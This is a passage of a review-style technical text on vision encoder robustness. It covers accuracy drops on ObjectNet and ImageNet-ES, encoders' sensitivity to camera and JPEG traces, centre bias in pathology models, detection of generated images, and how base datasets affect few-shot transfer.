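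An object's surroundings explain part of the overall drop in accuracy. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points when images were cropped to the object. Both it and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimate that accuracy with cropping is still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Viewpoint, rotation and unusual specimens could all contribute to the remaining gap.

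Rotating training pictures on a computer doesn't fully replace photographing objects from other sides, because a picture of the front of a chair doesn't show the back. Networks trained on rotated pictures do well when a test image is rotated in its own plane, but *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites evidence that they still do poorly when the object is turned in depth.

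Recent encoders have nevertheless recovered most of the lost accuracy on the shared classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of encoders trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and 22 million captioned videos. They classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names, without training on labelled ObjectNet pictures.

| Perception Encoder | Parameters | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
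|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 billion | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Large | 0.3 billion | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Largest | 1.9 billion | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The largest model's 85.4% score on ImageNet covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it doesn't show that ObjectNet has become the easier test. The lower score on all 313 classes could come from having more names to choose from, from weaker recognition of objects outside ImageNet, or both.

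In *MoE-ViE* (August 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues still used this model as the standard to match. Their results suggest that varied training images aren't the only reason for the progress. They trained two ordinary vision transformers on the same captioned web images. The smaller one, which cuts images into coarser squares, scored 67.5% on ImageNet and 50.6% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The larger one scored 79.7% and 74.9%, so the gap between the two tests shrank from 17 points to 5.

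### Light and camera settings in ImageNet-ES

ObjectNet does not control lighting or camera settings. To control both, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. They did this with the ceiling lamps on and off, and with many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). They also took five shots of each picture under each lighting condition with automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

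A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, from samples that give off no light. It contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 samples under six lighting conditions. The team tested twelve networks on both datasets, and the table gives the accuracy of four.

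| | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES, automatic | ImageNet-ES, manual average | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

Some of the photographs are so dark or so bright that little of the object is visible, and no encoder could recover the missing detail. But DINOv2-g recognised 84.3% of the automatically exposed ImageNet-ES photographs, so most of them must have contained enough information to identify the object. ResNet-50 recognised only 32.1% of the same photographs, so most of its errors were due to the network rather than the images.

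The two networks trained only on ImageNet lost the most accuracy. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g were trained on much larger collections, which probably included more kinds of light, but they are also much larger. Design matters too, since EfficientNet-B3 scored 62.0% on the automatic ImageNet-ES photographs while the larger ResNet-152 scored 41.1%, although both were trained on ImageNet-1k.

On ImageNet-ES, the first two networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. Camera makers design automatic exposure for human viewers, and it has difficulty with a bright screen in a dark room. It would probably have less difficulty with everyday photographs. With the single best manual setting, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% in the 2024 tests and DINOv2-g reached 94.2%, almost as good as on the original pictures. Some photographs taken with the most successful settings were too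 pale for people to make out easily.

Editing a badly exposed photograph doesn't seem to help much. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, found that the accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse with automatic exposure. With seven existing methods of adjusting CLIP to each test image, the best scores were only 58.2% and 41.7%. Adding digital changes in hue, saturation and brightness lowered the accuracy of all seven methods by 0.3 to 8.1 points on ImageNet-ES and changed it by less than a point on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

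Im and colleagues got much better results by choosing among photographs taken with 27 different settings. They kept the shots whose internal features were most like those of ImageNet photographs, then chose the label by a vote over CLIP's predictions for those shots. Accuracy reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. This fits the idea that encoders work best on pictures resembling familiar ones, although voting over several shots also helped.

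Training on the unusual conditions also helps. In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and it scored 49.6% on manually exposed test photographs. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from their studio raised the score to 55.8%. Strong digital alterations to the training pictures gave 49.1%, even though they raised accuracy on digitally corrupted pictures from 51.0% to 57.4%. The studio photographs for training and testing were taken in the same room, so the gain might be smaller with other cameras.

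### Training with more varied conditions

Adding pictures in new conditions usually makes the training set larger too. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) kept the number of training images constant to separate the effect of variety from that of size. They created pictures of furnished rooms on a computer and divided the lighting, surface materials and viewpoints into five sets each. The 250 materials, for example, were split into sets of 50. They reserved one set for testing and trained a ResNet-18 on images from one to four of the others. They repeated the experiment with photographs of toy vehicles, digitally altering the lighting and materials.

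| Unfamiliar condition in the test | Rooms, 1 training set | Rooms, 4 training sets | Vehicles, 1 training set | Vehicles, 4 training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

Variety helped in every case without any additional images. Part of the gain may come simply from the better chance that one of four sets resembles the test set. Viewpoint remained the hardest condition, plausibly because turning an object hides some parts and reveals others, whereas a change of light usually leaves its outline intact.

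The toy vehicles come from iLab-20M, a collection of 22 million images of 718 toys, each photographed from 88 viewpoints, in five kinds of light and at three focus settings. In *Learning Visual Variation for Object Recognition*, Leksut, Zhao and Itti used it to train networks to predict conditions such as pose as well as the type of vehicle. This made the networks better at recognising vehicles. DenseNet's accuracy, for example, rose from 85.6% to 91.6%.

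Attention to pose helps even though pose isn't part of what "van" means. The collection shows every toy in the same range of poses, so pose alone gives almost no information about the type of vehicle. An encoder can retain information about a recording condition without using it as a shortcut.

### Shape and position

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) used simple drawings to show how a condition that predicts the label affects which images an encoder treats as similar. They trained small convolutional networks to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. In a fraction $b$ of the training images, squares were always on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, while in the rest, position was random. They called $b$ the bias level.

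The three shapes were equally common at every bias level, and so were the three positions, so the link between shape and position is visible in a table of shapes against positions but not in separate counts of each. A fraction $b+(1-b)/3$ of the images fit the pattern, and Cramér's $V$ for the table is exactly $b$.

O'Mahony and colleagues then took 1,000 test images in which shape and position were unrelated. They computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair, and sorted the results first by shape and then by position.

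| Bias level ($V$) | Training images that fit the pattern | Grouping by shape | Grouping by position | Accuracy on unbiased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Clear | None visible | High |
| 0.5 | 67% | Even clearer | Some | Highest |
| 0.7 | 80% | Less clear | More | Reduced |
| 0.9 | 93% | Unclear | Clear | Near chance |

At a bias level of 0.9, the networks treated two images as similar mainly if their shapes were in the same place. The network design and the three shapes were the same at every bias level, so the link between shape and position caused the change. However, O'Mahony and colleagues judged the groupings by eye, and position is an unusually easy cue in such simple drawings. The bias level at which networks rely mainly on a shortcut could be quite different for photographs.

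Accuracy on the training images was high at every bias level, so it did not reveal the bias. Accuracy on the unbiased test would not have revealed the early effects either. Networks trained at bias levels from 0.1 to 0.5 did better on that test than networks trained without bias, perhaps because the extra cue made learning easier at first. At level 0.5, where test accuracy was highest, position had already begun to affect which images the networks represented as similar.

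## Do encoders group images by camera and compression as well as by content?

Some recording conditions leave traces that people can hardly see. A phone and an older digital camera process the same scene differently, and saving a photograph as a JPEG removes some of its fine detail. Ramos and colleagues tested how 47 frozen encoders respond to such traces. Of these, 24 learned from captions, 11 from class labels and 12 from images alone. Many of the embeddings contained information about the camera or the compression, and in some encoders this information changed which images were nearest neighbours. Stojnić and colleagues, mostly the same team, later trained encoders on altered datasets to find out why.

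### Reading the settings from an embedding

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of fixed patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Lower quality settings use coarser rounding. The format can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Ramos and colleagues created six settings by combining three fairly high quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing colour. They saved each ImageNet photograph with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the frozen embedding. Because the choice was random, the content of the picture could not help the probe identify the setting.

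With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It also passed 80% with those encoders when identifying which of three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing had been used. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify. Some encoders trained with class labels, mainly ConvNeXt models, did nearly as well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

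The camera behind a photograph can't be changed afterwards, so Ramos and colleagues collected pictures with recorded settings. Their set, FlickrExif, contains 356,459 Flickr photographs from January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten per photographer per month. They explain that if photographers often use a high ISO at night, a probe might predict ISO just by recognising night scenes. They therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a narrow frame, and checked on ImageNet that encoders could no longer recognise objects in pictures masked this way. They also used different photographers for training and testing.

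Even from the frame, the probe identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and more than 30% with some. Guessing would give 11%. The frame still shows whether a picture is light or dark, so the masking doesn't fully solve the problem with ISO, but brightness alone is unlikely to identify a manufacturer. Accuracy for camera settings in general was higher without masking, which suggests that content and settings are related in these photographs.

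Differences between training types are less certain for cameras than for compression. In the first published version, Ramos and colleagues reported that most self-supervised encoders and the caption-trained SigLIP models retained little camera information. When they later gave all encoders the same crop size before masking, the gaps narrowed, and self-supervised encoders had the highest accuracy on some camera settings.

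Probes trained on ImageNet-ES, the photographs of a screen taken with controlled camera settings, did well above chance for all three types of encoder. But ISO values in ImageNet-ES go up to 12,800, compared with 3,200 in FlickrExif, so many of the differences are probably visible to people too.

### Camera type among the nearest neighbours

A probe can find information that has little effect on similarity, as the six-picture example showed. Ramos and colleagues therefore counted how many of each photograph's nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, either a smartphone or a conventional digital camera. If the two types are equally common, we would expect 50% of the neighbours to match by chance.

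| Encoder | Trained with | Same camera type, 10 nearest | Same camera type, 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input) | Captions | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Captions | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Class labels | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | Class labels | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| MoCo v3 (ViT-B) | Images alone | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | Images alone | 54.1% | 53.0% |

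On average, seven of an image's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP came from the same type of camera as the image, compared with between five and six in DINOv2. Encoders trained without captions reached at most 58.3%, and those trained with captions at least 59.0%, so the ranges of the two groups are barely separated.

The researchers didn't mask the pictures for this count. People may photograph different subjects with phones than with cameras, and the phone pictures are generally more recent. An encoder that groups pictures by subject or period would therefore also group them by camera type to some extent, so the 70.0% can't be attributed to camera traces alone.

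### Giving right or wrong answers the same compression

To separate compression from content, Ramos and colleagues used a k-NN classifier and changed only how they had processed the images. For each test image, they divided the labelled images into positives, which belong to the same class, and negatives, which belong to other classes. Then they compared several arrangements:

1. In "all-same", every labelled image has the same setting as the test image. This is the baseline.
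2. In "all-diff", every labelled image has one other setting.
3. In "pos-same", the positives have the test image's setting and the negatives have another.
4. In "neg-same", the negatives have the test image's setting and the positives have another.

Suppose the test image shows a husky. Based on content alone, its similarity is 0.60 to the closest labelled husky and 0.57 to the closest labelled beagle. A matching JPEG setting adds 0.05 to the similarity.

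| Arrangement | Similarity to the husky | Similarity to the beagle | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 0.65 | 0.62 | Husky |
| All-diff | 0.60 | 0.57 | Husky |
| Pos-same | 0.65 | 0.57 | Husky |
| Neg-same | 0.60 | 0.62 | Beagle |

In this example, compression changes the order of the labelled images only when it differs between the right and wrong answers. In the experiments, likewise, accuracy in "all-diff" was usually only slightly below the baseline, while "pos-same" and "neg-same" had large effects on some encoders. A conventional robustness test changes the test images but not the labelled ones, so it resembles "all-diff" and would miss most of the problem.

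JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method usually had none. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. In one example from Ramos and colleagues, which used a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class at baseline, compared with eight in "pos-same" and two in "neg-same". This example may not be typical, because it covers a single picture and one of the most affected encoders.

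These two arrangements are artificial because they require a new set of labelled images for every test image, and the experimenter has to know the right answer to build it. In a fifth arrangement, which is closer to ordinary use, each labelled image had a random setting. Accuracy was again only slightly below the baseline, as one would expect if random settings favour right and wrong answers equally. The large effects occur only when the setting is linked to the class.

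### Finding the same scene with another camera

For a test with real cameras, Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, a dataset of 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle the same, left the flash off and used automatic exposure.

The encoder receives one picture of a pair, the query, and has to find the other in a collection. The right answer always comes from the other type of camera, and only the wrong answers differ between the two conditions. In the "different" condition, all the wrong answers also come from the other type, so camera type doesn't help identify the right answer. In the "same" condition, all the wrong answers come from the query's type of camera, so the right answer is the only picture from the other type.

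Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the right picture ranks first. Every encoder scored lower on this measure when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type. In the worst cases, recall fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. Caption-trained encoders again lost the most, and self-supervised encoders were among the least affected.

Both pictures in a pair show the same scene, so content can't explain the drop as it might explain the neighbour counts. The test shows that the look of a camera's pictures can outweigh a nearly identical scene, although most encoders still found the right picture most of the time. It doesn't establish that the cause is invisible, because most of the phones date from 2018 or later and all the cameras from 2014 or earlier, so their pictures may differ visibly in colour, sharpness and noise.

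### Hospitals and surveillance cameras

Some collections have a similar problem without any intervention by researchers. Laboratories stain tissue samples in different ways and use different scanners, so a microscope image carries traces of the hospital it came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders made for such images. They used 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and calculated

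$$R_k=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same type of cancer}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

over the $k=50$ nearest neighbours of every patch. In this collection, two random patches are equally likely to share a cancer type or a centre (about 21% in each case), so a value of 1 means that the two matter equally. Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1. The scores ranged from 0.74 for an encoder called Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2. Ten patches came from each slide, and patches from one slide share both cancer type and centre. This pulls every score towards 1, so the true imbalance may be larger.

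They also examined the errors of a k-NN classifier. Two of the cancers had images from all five centres, so if centres didn't matter, 20% of the neighbours that contributed to a wrong answer should come from the test patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. This is the "neg-same" problem in real data, because images of the wrong class are close to the test image when they share its recording conditions.

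Caption training doesn't always make an encoder more sensitive to recording conditions. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that the two pathology encoders trained on images and text were less influenced by the medical centre than all the encoders trained on images alone, the reverse of the result for photographs. One possible reason is that pathology captions describe the tissue and have little connection with the hospital, but the comparison doesn't test this.

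A third example comes from systems that find the same person in pictures from several surveillance cameras. In *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, Song, Park and Lee (2025) grouped the systems' image embeddings into clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well an image's cluster predicted which camera took it. On the CUHK03-NP dataset, perfect clusters with one person in each would score 0.1. The seven systems tested, none of them trained on that dataset, scored between 1.6 and 17.6. But each camera also has its own viewpoint and background, so these scores reflect much more than sensor traces.

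### Compression linked to class in the training set

Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders retain more traces of the camera and processing because their training rarely alters the images. Self-supervised methods often blur and recolour pictures and then require the altered versions of a picture to have matching embeddings, which discourages reliance on fine detail. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder on 15 million captioned YFCC images with and without such alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing but had a smaller and less consistent effect on traces of the camera. They can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without them and still retains relatively little about JPEG settings.

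This may explain why some encoders keep the traces, but not why training would favour them. To test their proposal that the traces act as a shortcut, Stojnić and colleagues first measured the link between JPEG settings and classes. Cramér's $V$ was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, the larger collection with roughly 21,000 classes and 14 million images.

Both values are low, and the researchers say they are hard to interpret on their own. Some of each value is noise, since chance alone would give a $V$ of about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. Removing the chance part of $\chi^2$ leaves roughly 0.038 and 0.054, so ImageNet-21k still has the higher value.

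Stojnić and colleagues then compared existing encoders of four designs, each trained on one of the two collections. Those trained on ImageNet-21k consistently retained more information about recording conditions, and that information interfered more with their class predictions. This agrees with the proposal but is weak evidence for it, because the training procedures differed somewhat and ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many images and many more narrow classes, which may make encoders more sensitive to fine detail.

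Their main experiment kept the photographs and classes the same. They recompressed all of ImageNet-1k with 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class. Each image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each of seven versions of the dataset, with $p$ between 0 and 100%. Cramér's $V$ was roughly equal to $p$ in these versions.

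The 22 settings were about equally common at every level of $p$, so the experiment changed only how closely they were tied to classes. The setting alone was also far from enough to identify the class, because about 45 classes shared each one. Even at $p=100\%$, a guess based only on the setting would be right about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% without it.

As the link between class and compression grew stronger, probes identified JPEG settings more accurately, starting from near chance at $p=0$. The gap between "pos-same" and "neg-same" accuracy also grew, so compression had more influence on which images were close. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images hardly changed when the link was weak but fell substantially when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images with the same link as in training, so a developer who tested the encoder only on data from the same source would see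 an improvement.

At $p=100\%$, a two-dimensional map of images from two classes separated them by JPEG setting, with the classes almost completely mixed. The encoder was trained on each class under only one setting, so it had no examples from which to learn that the setting was irrelevant.

The same trends appeared with two vision transformers, and when the researchers linked classes to 13 amounts of resizing instead of JPEG settings. Linking all the images in some classes to a setting had a stronger effect than linking some of the images in every class.

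The experiment is good evidence that such a link can cause the sensitivity. How much the link contributes to the sensitivity of ordinary encoders is less clear, because the measured link in ImageNet-1k is weaker than even a $p$ of 10%. The network trained on the original ImageNet did retain more information about JPEG settings than the one trained at $p=0$. But assigning each image a random setting also exposes the network to every class under all 22 settings, which may train it to ignore them more thoroughly than ordinary photographs would.

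A result with artificial images raises the same doubt. Stojnić and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of ImageNet's classes, saved them all with the same high-quality JPEG setting, and trained on them.

| | No sensitivity | Trained on ImageNet photographs | Trained on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 29.9% |
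| Probe accuracy, amount of resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between "pos-same" and "neg-same", JPEG | 0 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap between "pos-same" and "neg-same", resizing | 0 | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |

No camera took these pictures and their final compression was identical, yet the sensitivity was about as high as usual. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs, including their links with content. A simpler possible explanation is that a network trained only on identically compressed images may not learn to ignore compression, so it could show some sensitivity without using any shortcut.

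### Camera settings linked to captions

For caption training, Stojnić and colleagues used Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of its images still had their camera settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the camera settings differed by topic. Pictures of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

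They gave each image a label that combined the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO, and made three subsets of 6.4 million images. They drew the baseline subset at random. To strengthen the link between label and topic, they took only images from each label's 40 most common topics. To weaken it, they reduced every topic within a label to the size of that label's rarest topic. Cramér's $V$ was 0.255 for the baseline, 0.396 for the stronger link and 0.166 for the weaker link. These values aren't comparable with the JPEG ones, because each label combines four properties.

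The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each subset using CLIP's training method. With the stronger link, recording conditions consistently interfered more with which images the encoder treated as similar, while the weaker link tended to reduce this interference. ImageNet classification accuracy was highest with the weaker link and lowest with the stronger one. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt gave similar results.

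The probes did not clearly show that a stronger link made camera settings easier to read from the embeddings, but it did give recording conditions more influence on similarity. Both can be true, since an encoder can give information more weight without containing more of it. Stojnić and colleagues treat the effect on similarity as the more important measure, which is reasonable for nearest-neighbour uses.

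This test is closer to ordinary training than the JPEG experiment because the links came from real photographs, but it is less controlled. The three subsets contain different images, and choosing only the most common topics for each label may reduce the variety of pictures, which could lower accuracy even if the encoder did not use the camera settings. The researchers checked that topics common in one subset were generally common in the others, which addresses only part of this concern.

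### From the first layers to the last

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether an encoder picks up traces of compression early and discards them later by training probes on the output of each of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. Probes could already identify JPEG settings accurately after the second block, and their accuracy rose again after the third. This held whether the network had trained on the original ImageNet or on the version with a strong link between compression and class.

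The JPEG setting then became harder to identify in the later blocks of the network trained on the original images, but even easier in those of the other network. So early layers learn to detect compression even without a strong link, but the link affects whether later layers discard that information or pass it on to the final embedding. Altering the images more heavily during ordinary training reduced the probes' accuracy.

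*Déjà VAE* (2026) cites work in which probes on the final layer of more recent encoders, such as DINOv3, were "essentially blind" to real photographs whose only alteration was a pass through an image generator's autoencoder. Its own detector uses intermediate layers instead.

Linking classes to JPEG settings also made other properties easier to identify, including the amount of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture. How easily resizing could be identified changed across the layers in the same way as for compression, and it remained easy to identify at the end, although the researchers had not linked it to the classes. A plausible reason is that compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine detail, so a feature that responds to one will often respond to the others. When Stojnić and colleagues tested remedies, reducing sensitivity to JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity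 to other properties. They point out that this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in which reducing one type of bias strengthened others. That work dealt with visible cues such as watermarks, which may have less in common with one another.

### Detecting generated images

Ramos and colleagues warn that someone could exploit encoders' sensitivity to camera and compression traces by manipulating those traces to mislead a system. The same sensitivity may also help to detect generated images, which often differ from photographs in fine detail.

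Stojnić and colleagues tested the second possibility with networks from the JPEG experiment. They classified each image as real or generated by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour in a collection of both kinds. Networks trained with a link of 50% or 100% detected generated images noticeably better than the network trained on the original ImageNet. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to recording conditions partly explains why CLIP is good at detecting generated images, though it was not trained to do so.

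Other evidence doesn't fit a simple ranking of encoders by sensitivity to recording conditions. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained linear classifiers on several frozen encoders, using pictures from one generator, and tested them on ten. They measured the chance that a random generated picture scores as more likely to be fake than a random real one. The largest DINOv3 encoder averaged 98.8%, compared with 84.9% for OpenCLIP, even though the DINO family is usually among the least sensitive to recording conditions. Size accounts for much of this lead, since a smaller DINOv3 encoder averaged only 89.6%.

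Cozzolino and colleagues also used a generator to copy real photographs, usually without changing what they showed. The detector's score still changed a great deal, so it must have responded to something other than content. The differences useful for detection were mainly in coarse and medium-sized patterns. Compression mostly affects fine patterns, so the detector based on DINOv3 stayed fairly accurate after strong JPEG compression or resizing.

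*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports the reverse ranking with another method. Its detector, which is based on small changes to each image's fine detail, worked much better with CLIP than with DINOv2 or DINOv3. The paper suggests that DINO training may suppress the fine traces this method needs. Sensitivity to compression and cameras therefore seems to help detectors that depend on fine detail, while others can do well without it.

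## What happens when a biased encoder is used in a new domain?

Developers usually take an image encoder trained on a large general collection and apply it to new classes or kinds of image, rather than train one from scratch for each task. This practice is called transfer. The encoder's existing neighbourhoods help if the new classes differ in ways it has already learned to detect. But they cause errors if several new classes fall inside one neighbourhood, or if the new pictures differ from the old ones in lighting, camera or surroundings.

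For instance, the linear network trained on dog breeds and vehicles would easily separate foxes from buses, but not foxes from wolves.

### Measuring the separation of new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measured how well an encoder $f$ separates two classes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by their class-distance normalised variance (CDNV),

$$V_f(Q_1,Q_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1)+\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\,\lVert\mu_f(Q_1)-\mu_f(Q_2)\rVert^2}.$$

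Here $\mu_f$ is the mean embedding of a class, and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ is the average squared distance of its embeddings from that mean. A low value means both classes are compact compared with the distance between them.

Suppose foxes, wolves and buses each have a variance of 1. If the squared distance between the fox and bus means is 25, their CDNV is 2/50, or 0.04. If the squared distance between the fox and wolf means is 1, their CDNV is 2/2, or 1. A typical fox is then as far from the fox mean as the fox mean is from the wolf mean.

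Recording conditions can raise or lower the CDNV. Suppose lighting adds another number to each embedding, +2 by day and −2 at night. If half the pictures of each animal are taken at night, both variances rise to 5, and so does the CDNV for foxes and wolves. If all the fox pictures are taken at night and all the wolf pictures by day, the variances stay at 1 but the squared distance rises to 17, so the CDNV falls to 0.06. The classes now look well separated, but the low CDNV comes mostly from lighting, a shortcut that would usually place a wolf photographed at night closer to the fox mean.

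The CDNV also doesn't depend on the direction in which a class varies. Suppose two classes each have a total variance of 1 and the squared distance between their means is 1, which gives a CDNV of 1. A classifier assigns each picture to the nearer mean. If each class varies only along the line between the means, following a normal distribution, the classifier is wrong 31% of the time. If the same variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, it is wrong less than once in a million.

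*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) therefore counts only the variance along the line between the means. Dividing this variance by the squared distance between the means gives 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. When the means are known exactly, the error for a pair of classes is at most about four times this ratio, whatever the shape of the distributions. In several kinds of self-supervised training, the ratio fell sharply even when the ordinary CDNV stayed large.

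### When collapse carries over to new classes

Under neural collapse, the variance within each training class shrinks towards zero, and the CDNV shrinks with it. Galanti and colleagues proved that new classes should also have a low CDNV on average, under three main conditions:

1. The old and new classes are random draws from the same population of classes.
2. There are many old classes, with many training images in each.
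3. The encoder keeps the means of all classes at least some minimum distance apart.

Their bound on the expected CDNV of two new classes is the average CDNV of the old classes plus terms that shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is the number of old classes. Going from 64 classes to 1,000 would cut these terms to about a quarter of their size. They grow quickly as the minimum distance between class means approaches zero.

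To test this, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes and measured the CDNV of classes left out of training. With more training classes, the new classes had a lower CDNV, and a linear classifier trained on five labelled images per class became more accurate. The CDNV of the training classes tended to rise, because more classes are harder to learn. The new classes remained much less compact than the training classes, except on a collection of handwritten characters.

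The theorem is about averages, so it allows a few pairs of classes to have almost no separation. Its first condition may also fail in a new domain, since types of tumour, for example, are not a random draw from the population that produced ImageNet's classes. If an encoder gives foxes and wolves nearly the same mean, the minimum distance between class means is close to zero and the bound is useless.

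Even when the conditions hold, CDNV only loosely bounds accuracy. For two classes with a CDNV of 0.04 and five labelled images each, the paper's general bound guarantees only that the error is at most 77%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's bounds for normally distributed embeddings are much tighter.

### Which training classes help

Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, kept the recognition method fixed and changed the classes used to train the encoder. In each test, a classifier received five labelled images from each of five new classes. It assigned each remaining image to the class whose examples had the highest average cosine similarity to it. With five classes, random guessing would be 20% accurate.

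| Classes used to train the encoder | New Mini-ImageNet classes | New bird species |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own training classes | 78.95% | 90.32% |
| 64 random classes, 38,400 images | 75.48% | 58.03% |
| About 6,000 classes, about 7 million images | 96.91% | 90.89% |

The benchmark's own training classes were 64 ImageNet classes in the first test and 100 bird species in the second. Training on just 5,885 images of those birds worked about as well as training on more than a thousand times as many general images. Training on 64 random classes probably did little to teach the encoder the differences between birds, so it placed the new species close together.

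The 96.91% may be slightly inflated. The large training set excluded the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, but it came from the same hierarchy and could still contain broader or narrower versions of the test classes. For the bird test, Sbai and colleagues removed the 296 training classes that contained the closest matches to the test images.

The number of classes also mattered when the number of images stayed the same. With 38,400 images, training on about 384 classes of 100 images gave roughly 5 points higher accuracy on Mini-ImageNet than training on 64 classes of 600. For birds, accuracy was highest with even more classes and very few images in each. Part of the benefit comes from the labels themselves, since splitting each class into visually distinct groups improved accuracy without new images when there were too few classes. This splitting required features from an encoder already trained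 on the 6,000 classes, because features from a self-supervised encoder were not good enough.

Sbai and colleagues found that encoders performed best on new classes when the images within each training class varied slightly less than average. They ranked the classes by the variance of their embeddings and trained encoders on 64 classes from each tenth of the ranking. They kept the average distance to the test classes constant, because classes of similar variety might otherwise also be unusually close to the test classes. Performance differed by around 5 points with this control and by much more without it, especially for birds, so resemblance to the new classes seems to matter more than variety.

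Jiang and colleagues examined resemblance more directly. They trained eight few-shot methods on 64 classes of living things, excluding dogs, and tested them with one labelled image per class on other living things or on instruments, a broad branch of ImageNet that includes vehicles. As the number of training images per class increased from 10 to 1,200, accuracy on living things rose quickly up to about 200 images and slowly after that. Accuracy on instruments hardly improved beyond 100 images.

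They then added up to 64 more training classes. Adding classes of living things kept improving recognition of living things, but adding artefacts eventually made it worse. With a fixed number of images, more classes were better than more images per class only if the added classes were at least as relevant to the test as the original ones. With 20,000 images in total, accuracy also fell as the number of classes rose from 100 to 10,000, at which point each class had only two images.

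In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained and tested the same eight methods on each of five datasets, using different classes for training and testing. With the larger of two networks, average accuracy was 91.7% for handwritten characters, 59.8% for places, 57.5% for ImageNet objects, 56.7% for flowers and 51.4% for food. Among places, objects and food, accuracy was higher where the gap between consistency within classes and similarity between classes was larger. Flowers had the smallest gap but higher accuracy than food.

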